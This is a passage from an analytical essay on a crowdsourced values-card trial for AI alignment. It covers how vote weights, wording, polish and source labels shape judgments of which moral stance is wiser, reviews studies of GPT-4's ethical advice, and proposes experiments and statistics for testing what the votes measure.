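Changing the weights can change which stance wins. If people give care 60% of the weight, B wins by 5.2 to 4.2, although nobody has changed their opinion of how reflective or caring either stance is. The weights might differ between people, or between a frightened girl's question about abortion and a factual question about weapons. A story about an exhausted narrator might also make care seem more important. If the weights change from one pair to the next, even one person's judgments can form a cycle, as Tversky expected with his gambles.

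The results of Rudnev and colleagues also suggest that the two qualities interact. In their fitted model, the effect of socio-emotional awareness on perceived wisdom is

−0.15 + 0.09*R*

where *R* is reflective orientation on the model's scale. The effect is negative until *R* reaches about 1.7, then becomes positive. If stances work like people, adding a line about kindness would make a thoughtful card seem wiser and a thoughtless one seem more foolish. A fixed rule of this kind still gives each stance a single score, but an editor couldn't tell from the score how to improve the card.

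Organisers can estimate the weights by asking a separate group to rate each card for both qualities and then fitting

log-odds that A beats B = *w*₁(*R*ᴀ − *R*ʙ) + *w*₂(*C*ᴀ − *C*ʙ)

*R* and *C* are a card's average ratings for reflectiveness and care, and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are their weights. Fitting the formula separately for each context would show whether the weights change. Organisers could add terms for length, breadth and appeal to see how much of the vote these explain. The halo effect makes the weights harder to estimate. If the differences in reflectiveness and care have a correlation of 0.69, the margin of error for each weight is 1/√(1 − 0.69²) ≈ 1.4 times as wide as it would be if they were uncorrelated.

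### When moral advice is well written

GPT-4 wrote the trial's cards and stories, so research on how people react to moral texts by language models is relevant. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compares GPT-4 with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. GPT-4 answered 20 dilemmas from the column, with one of Appiah's replies as a model for its style. Its replies averaged 323 words, and Appiah's averaged 343.

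In a pilot study, laypeople, business students and a panel of academics and clergy judged the advice without knowing who had written it. Those who saw both replies chose GPT-4's as more useful 57% of the time. The preference was clearest among the laypeople (59.6%) and not statistically significant among the experts (55.5%). Ratings from those who saw one reply at a time did not differ significantly, so the format mattered here too. In the main experiment, which had 642 participants in three groups, the group that read both replies without being told who wrote them chose GPT-4's 53.7% of the time, close enough to even that another 20 dilemmas could easily have put Appiah ahead.

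When another group read the same replies with the sources named, GPT-4's share fell to 46.8%, so the label alone lowered it by about seven percentage points. *A moral Turing test* (2026) reports no overall preference between justifications written by humans and by language models, but people agreed more with those they believed a human had written, whether or not one had. Participants in that study guessed the source themselves, so some may have attributed a text to a human because they agreed with it. Meincke and colleagues assigned the labels at random, so their experiment is better evidence that a label can change a judgment.

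Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the quality of the advice from how smoothly GPT-4 expressed it. This is a bigger problem in studies that didn't match the texts as closely. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) asked 286 Americans to compare GPT-4's explanations of why an act was or wasn't wrong with explanations the researchers had picked as the best from a university class of 68. Before they knew a computer was involved, participants rated the writer of GPT-4's answers as more virtuous, fair, trustworthy and intelligent than the students.

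GPT-4's answers were 25% longer on average (405 characters against 324). After participants learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair, 70% said the answers differed in length, and 70% mentioned word choice. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the higher ratings to style. Aharoni and colleagues had already warned that style and content are hard to separate, because people use word choice to work out what a text means.

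GPT-4's lead was largest for intelligence and rationality, and there was no difference in compassion. Intelligence and rationality would make an author seem wise if reflectiveness counts for more than care, as Rudnev and colleagues found. So GPT-4's usual style could make almost any stance seem wiser. This matters less when GPT-4 has written both cards, but its style may still suit some stances better than others.

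The evidence on breadth is mixed. In *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (Howe, Fay and colleagues, 2023), 404 people read a question from an advice column with two replies, and found ChatGPT's more balanced and complete than the columnist's. But on four of the dilemmas from The Ethicist, participants were less likely to choose GPT-4 if they had read the advice than if they hadn't. Appiah gave clear directions in these cases, while GPT-4 was more abstract. The cases were also less emotional than most, such as whether to move someone's unattended beach gear. People may like a broad answer to a painful question but prefer a definite one when the question is practical.

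Participants in these experiments judged usefulness, virtue, agreement and similar qualities, not which of two stances was wiser. The results are a reason to check how values cards are worded, but they don't show how much the wording affected the trial.

### What endorsement can show

Klingefjord and colleagues think people recognise a gain in wisdom through their own experience. This makes it natural to ask participants whether they accept the stances placed above their own, and the organisers rely heavily on the finding that 89% approved of where their stance was placed. They cite it as evidence that the process makes people less ideological, and as a sign that humans could check the moral reasoning of an AI system more capable than themselves.

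One clear advantage of this view is that there is no agreed standard to use instead. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned to give ethical advice from a medical ethicist's verdicts. The program could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed, and medical ethicists disagree about cases, principles and whole frameworks. A critic who says the crowd chose the wrong stance would have to explain which experts are right and why.

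But a critic could reply that the organisers' own definition requires more than the survey measured, because it describes people who have already learned to choose by the wiser stance. Participants had only read about the stance placed above theirs, so those who accepted that placement were at best predicting how they would feel after learning to live by the stance. Some may have accepted it because the organisers told them other people had voted for it, or because it seemed harmless.

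The organisers' example of reduced ideology has a similar weakness. In it, the participant who began by saying that abortion is murder ended up with the "Religious Adherence" card. The winning card in that part of the graph was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience. Someone with this participant's views might find the winning card wiser than "Religious Adherence" and still object that neither card mentions the life of the child. The process would then have avoided the disagreement without resolving it.

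Edelman and colleagues later set a higher standard in a 2025 paper, distinguishing value changes that people would endorse after reflection and further deliberation from those caused by pressure or manipulation. The trial's survey can't make this distinction because participants answered it soon after taking part. Asking again later would help but wouldn't be enough, because the effects of persuasion can also last.

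Organisers could add a control group to test what the 89% endorsement reflects. Half the participants would see their stance with its real neighbours, and half would see the same cards with the wiser and less wise neighbours swapped. Everyone would say whether the position was fair, and the organisers would explain the swap afterwards. If 80% also approved of the swapped position, most of the endorsement would come from participants accepting whatever they were shown. If only 30% did, participants would be paying attention to the direction, though they might still be judging it by which stances appealed to them.

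### Asking about the same pair in other words

Organisers can test whether "wiser" means more than "nicer" by randomly assigning participants to different questions about the same pairs of stances. One group says which stance is wiser, another which is more appealing, and a third which most people would approve of. Each person should get only one question per pair, because people who see several may exaggerate the differences between the questions. The table gives four invented results for a pair in which 70% say that B is wiser.

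| B is wiser | B is more appealing | Most people would approve of B | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 71% | 52% | People may be choosing what they like |
| 70% | 53% | 69% | People may be choosing what they think others approve of |
| 70% | 46% | 49% | "Wiser" seems to mean something else |
| 70% | 70% | 71% | This pair can't separate the explanations |

The result in the last row could be common, since people may well like wise stances and expect others to approve of them. Organisers should therefore include pairs for which they expect the answers to differ, such as a demanding stance that few people enjoy and a comfortable one that requires little. With 200 votes per question, the margin of error for the difference between two questions is about 9 percentage points on a single pair. It falls to about 2 points when the difference is averaged over 20 pairs with separate voters.

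A fourth group should get a question based directly on the definition. For the parenting example, it could be "Would a parent who has learned to spark a child's curiosity still need to teach discipline?" Organisers could also ask this of participants who have just said that curiosity is wiser. If 70% of the crowd say curiosity is wiser, but 60% of those people think the parent would still need discipline, then only 28% of the crowd have made the judgment that the arrow is supposed to represent. This is probably the easiest useful test, because it adds one question to a survey that organisers already have to run.

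### Rewriting the cards

To measure the effect of polish, an editor can write a plain and a polished version of each card, with the same number of items and about the same length. One group compares polished curiosity with plain discipline, and another compares plain curiosity with polished discipline. If curiosity gets 78% of the votes in the first comparison and 58% in the second, the log-odds are 1.27 and 0.32. Half their sum is 0.79, which corresponds to a 69% preference for curiosity when both cards are equally polished. Half their difference is 0.47, so if two stances were equally good, the polished one would win about 62% of the time.

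The editor might accidentally change a stance while simplifying its wording. Organisers can check this by asking other people whether someone following either version would attend to exactly the same things, which is one of the trial's criteria for merging cards. They could test length in the same way and hide the titles from a random half of participants.

To test whether participants favour breadth, the organisers could include a card that covers every concern but gives a parent no guidance, such as "Attend to whatever matters most for this child". If it beats most of the specific cards, participants are rewarding breadth for its own sake, and the organisers should be suspicious of any broad stance that wins.

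To test for partisanship, organisers could take cards that majorities of both parties have supported and tell some participants about the Republican majority, others about the Democratic one and the rest about neither. Everything participants were told would be true. If Republicans and Democrats each favour a card more when they hear that their own party supports it, some of the votes reflect party loyalty.

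### Asking voters for their reasons

Participants could also explain their votes in a sentence or two before anyone tells them what the organisers mean by "wiser". "She understands now what the discipline was for" fits the definition, whereas "she sounds happier" fits liking. Two raters who don't know how the person voted would sort the reasons into categories, and the organisers would check how well they agree, using Cohen's kappa:

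κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of reasons on which the raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of the reasons and would agree on 50% by chance, κ is 0.6.

Short explanations are hard to sort consistently. When Aharoni and colleagues had two trained raters code people's reasons for thinking that a computer had written a text, the raters reached at least moderate agreement on only one theme, whether the text seemed rational or emotional (a weighted kappa of 0.65). People can also invent a respectable reason after they have voted. Their explanations are therefore most useful for finding misunderstandings, and the experiments with wording and style are a better way for organisers to find out what caused the votes.

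### Comparing the crowd with people who have lived through it

Some people have changed stance themselves. A parent who relied on discipline for years and then learned to follow the child's interests knows whether discipline became unnecessary. Organisers could recruit such parents and ask about their own change instead of using a story from GPT-4. This comes closest to testing the definition directly, because these parents have learned to choose by the second stance.

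The organisers would also need to ask parents who moved the other way, from curiosity to discipline, because people tend to defend their choices and may describe any change as a gain. If 80% of those who moved to curiosity call it a gain and 76% of those who moved to discipline do too, their experience doesn't support an arrow in either direction. If the figures are 80% and 25%, it supports the arrow to curiosity much better than a crowd's reaction to a story about astronomy does. The children in the two groups may differ, so the organisers should compare parents whose children had similar problems at similar ages.

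A crowd that disagrees with experienced people may still be right. Parents may be tired or want to believe they did the right thing, and people with the same experience can disagree, as the women who had considered an abortion did in the trial. But if people who have experienced both stances consistently reject an arrow that the crowd supports, organisers should remove it until they know why. Their reasons would be particularly useful, because the crowd may have overlooked something that is obvious only to people who have tried both.
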